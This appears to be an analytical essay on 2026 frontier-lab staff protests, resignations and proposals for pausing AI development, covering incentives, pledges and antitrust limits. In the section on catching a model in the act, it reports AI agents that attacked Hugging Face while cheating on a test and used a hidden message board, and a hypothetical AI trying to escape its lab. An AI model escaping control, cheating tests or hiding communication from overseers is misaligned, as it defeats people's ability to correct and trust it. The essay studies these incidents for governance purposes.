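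Support varied between companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces a rough count by the AI researcher Andrew Trask from the evening of the launch.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 (most of Google left out) | 1.9% |

Anthropic's chief executive had signed, so his staff could sign safely and were perhaps even expected to. Across all the companies, 267 of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day (about 24%) stayed anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

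Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, thought the letter played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately. thezvi replied that the vague wording was deliberate and let people with different views sign. Both are right, because the vagueness attracted signatures but left the labs with nothing they had to do.

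On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models, resigned from Anthropic. He had earlier worked at OpenAI, and he wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he gave up equity that would have vested two months later. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%.

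Two days later Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times. That week Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed outside evaluators in every lab, then common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He added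 that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Altman soon agreed and matched his pledge on evaluators. Amodei did not cite staff appeals as a reason, and he had already signed the July letter, so it is unclear how much Coxon influenced him.

By November some employees wanted to go much further. In *Scoop*, an Axios article, Mills (2026) reports that both labs have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff disagree about whether to release such models or train new ones. Some of her sources think researchers can solve the problem of control, while others want the companies to stop training entirely. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson is right about internal use, but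 that is also a reason not to train the model at all, as the most worried employees want.

The accounts of what staff and executives say to each other in private come mostly from unnamed people.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade | Hubinger, publicly |
| Staff urged executives to pause development | Six unnamed people, in The Irish Times |
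| Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside rivals | Two unnamed attendees, in The Irish Times |
| The labs fear that agreeing to slow down could break antitrust law | Two unnamed people, in The Irish Times; Amodei publicly calls some coordination "legally challenging" |
| Unreleased models are hard or impossible to contain in tests | Unnamed sources, in Mills |
| Executives are out of touch with the danger | Several unnamed employees, in Mills |

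Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, which is a lot for a news story but a small, self-selected group out of the two companies' roughly 16,000 employees.

### The argument that leaders already know

These appeals raise a serious objection to any attempt to improve decisions by improving information:

1. Better information changes a decision only if the person deciding lacks a fact that would change it.
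2. The leaders of the labs already believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, and say so.
3. They continue to build more powerful AI anyway.
4. They therefore don't lack the decisive fact, and telling them more about the danger will not stop them.

The second premise is the weak point, because it concerns AI in general, while a leader decides about one model at a time. Suppose a leader believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe over a decade in which the lab will train 20 models. If every model were equally risky, each would carry about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.9^(1/20)). A leader willing to accept up to 2% per model would release them all unless someone showed that one was much riskier than average. An evaluation that put one model at 5% would then change the decision, even though the leader already believed in the danger.

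Hubinger's opinions follow this pattern. He rates the risk from present models as low and fears a later AI that arises when models improve themselves, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). In February 2025, Amodei received a message about a specific model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was days from release. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that senior safety staff feared the model could help someone make biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Amodei had been warning about such weapons for years, but he could not have known from his general views that this model raised that concern.

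A critic of the labs can answer that nobody should accept even a 0.5% chance of catastrophe on other people's behalf. That is a strong reply, but test results can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Better information helps only with leaders whose risk limit is low enough that a realistic finding could exceed it.

Coxon also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly. This is one person's impression of two large companies, but if he is right, the problem at Anthropic is partly a belief about competitors, which evidence could change.

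Whether evidence about competitors would be enough depends on what a lab wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison Axios uses, each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. Altman's reported offer to slow down alongside rivals suggests a more hopeful situation, in which a lab would rather pause if its rival does too. With invented values for one lab, it might look like this:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
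|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 8 | 0 |
| Lab continues | 6 | 4 |

If p is the probability that the rival pauses, this lab should pause when 8p is greater than 6p + 4(1 − p), or when p is above two-thirds. An evaluator who could confirm that the rival had stopped might therefore change the decision without revealing anything new about the lab's own models. But if continuing alone were worth 9 instead of 6, the lab would never pause voluntarily, however sure it was of its rival. Outsiders can't easily tell which case applies, because a lab in either case can offer to stop if everyone else does, and it doesn't have to act on that offer until they do.

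Money makes the second case more likely. In September both companies were planning to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic has since done so. Its shares fell below their initial price for the first time on 24 November, the day Axios published its story, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The fall may be unrelated to the story, but executives now have a daily measure of what investors think and no equivalent measure of risk.

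### Would catching a model in the act be enough?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in a 2024 blog post that even very specific evidence might not persuade a developer to stop. He imagined a lab whose staff catch its AI trying to escape. The AI can do almost all intellectual work and already does most of the lab's research. Some staff would want to switch it off, but Shlegeris thought the lab might well keep using it. Sceptics could say that the model was imitating stories from its training data or that a single odd incident proved little, and competitors would overtake a lab that stopped using the model.

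OpenAI's actions in 2026 support a weaker version of his argument. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped using the research model behind most of the activity and paused some other training, so evidence of this kind can make a lab stop. But it restarted its largest training run less than six weeks after identifying its agents as the attackers, and released GPT-6 Astra six days after that.

Stopping was also easier than in Shlegeris's example because OpenAI had never planned to sell the research model and the victim had already announced the break-in. The events of 27 June are a closer match. Responders found the agents' forbidden message board, nobody outside the company knew about it, and the test continued, although those responders had not seen an attack. OpenAI's suspension of the model for long tasks is a counterexample, since only its employees had seen that model fail.

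Shlegeris correctly predicted that people would have room to disagree about what such an incident meant. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, so an optimist can treat the attack as a training fault that OpenAI can correct. Amodei concluded instead that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He wrote that every lab should behave as if the attack had happened to it, though even he proposed slowing down rather than stopping.

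The argument will get stronger as labs rely more on AI for their research. If AI has doubled the pace of a lab's progress, switching it off halves that pace, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is already close to a doubling. A lab should therefore decide what evidence would make it stop, and should do so while it can still work reasonably well without the model.

### Changing what leaders stand to lose

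A board can set the conditions for a pause before anyone knows which model will meet them. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, reports that in a 2023 survey of 51 experts, 93% agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Such promises are easier to make early than to keep. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to hold back inadequately protected models, and OpenAI paused only part of its work on Astra although its rules for Critical models called for a halt.

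A promise binds a company more firmly if someone else has to agree to any change. Anthropic could give its Long-Term Benefit Trust that power. A milder version would have a weaker rule take effect only six months after the company adopted it. The lab could still weaken its rules, but not in time for a model it was about to release.

Boards can also tie executives' pay to safety, and investors can often vote on that pay. But basing pay on a badly chosen measure of safety can be worse than using none. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, gave its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year the rig exploded and 11 people died, because its overall accident rate had been low. The executives donated the money after a public outcry. Microsoft made security part of its senior executives' pay in 2024, after serious breaches, which shows that a large technology company can adopt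 such a scheme but not that the scheme works.

At an AI lab, a bonus would also be small next to the value of executives' shares. Someone with $1 billion in shares gains $10 million when the price rises by 1%, ten times a $1 million safety bonus. A better scheme would make executives keep their shares for several years and cancel some if an investigation found that they had ignored a warning. Executives would then have a reason to avoid receiving written warnings, so the scheme would need a reporting channel that keeps dated records.

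Employees can put pressure on a lab more quickly than investors can, because the lab can't train models without them. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board took him back within days. But they were defending their leader and the value of their shares, and a demand to stop development would put that value at risk.

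Google's experience in 2018 is a closer comparison. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. The staff won a real concession when Google decided not to renew the contract, though the project mattered little to its revenue. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in 2025.

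The July letter contained no demands of employers, so its signatures don't show how many people would refuse to work. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff could find out by collecting conditional pledges. For example, researchers could promise to stop work on a training run if the company broke a named safety rule, but only once 200 colleagues had promised the same. Nobody would have to risk their job alone, and executives would know beforehand how many researchers would stop work if the company broke the rule.

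Agreements between companies address the fear of being overtaken most directly. Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pause the related work and tell the others, who would then pause similar work. They would all resume once they had adequate safeguards. The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between the labs or a shared auditor who tests everyone's models. A company that stayed out would still gain from the pause, and Chinese developers are the obvious concern for American labs.

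Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law might also prevent a coordinated pause. Competitors who agree to produce less usually break the law. Good intentions may not help them, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that public safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. Labs would face less legal risk if each made its own public promise, though rivals could then withdraw more easily.

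Many people are nevertheless asking the labs to coordinate. In a letter on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged them to work together (New York State Assembly, 2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote when he signed the July letter that labs should start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved. On 22 November Pachocki called for "common limits" that labs could pass only if they understood how their models behave, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026). Altman praised the proposal. The best evidence that labs will copy each other is how quickly Altman matched Amodei's pledge on evaluators, but a lab gives up much less by letting in a few outsiders than by stopping a training run.

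### When the worried people leave

Any employee can resign without waiting for a board or a rival to act. Coxon also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Mishkin asked those who stayed to consider how to use their leverage. Their disagreement matters because each departure may weaken the next internal warning.

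The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). If the people who care most about an organisation's quality are the first to leave, it loses the critics who would have pressed hardest for improvement. Suppose six members of a team of 20 think a model is too dangerous, and four of them resign. The share of worried staff falls from 30% to 12.5% (2 of 16), although the model is as dangerous as before. A leader who surveys the team only after the resignations may find the result reassuring.

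In the short run, Coxon's departure had the opposite effect. Within days, Hubinger and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced similar fears under their own names, and members of Congress called for investigations. But Fortune (2026) counts at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements from frontier labs since 2023, and the labs kept training more capable models after each one. Some earlier alarms were also wrong or premature. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. An executive who remembers such predictions will find the next one easier to dismiss.

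Former employees can speak more freely, but what they know about a lab's models soon goes out of date. Some also move to a competitor. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to products, and signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. If many cautious researchers do the same, Anthropic's leaders will hear more warnings and leaders at the labs they left will hear fewer. The higher share of signatories at Anthropic is consistent with such moves, though Amodei's signature could explain it equally well.

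No published study measures how departures affect warnings inside AI labs, but a board could track this itself. A director could interview everyone who resigns from a safety or training team, ask which model or decision worried them, and check three months later whether anyone still at the company has taken up the concern.
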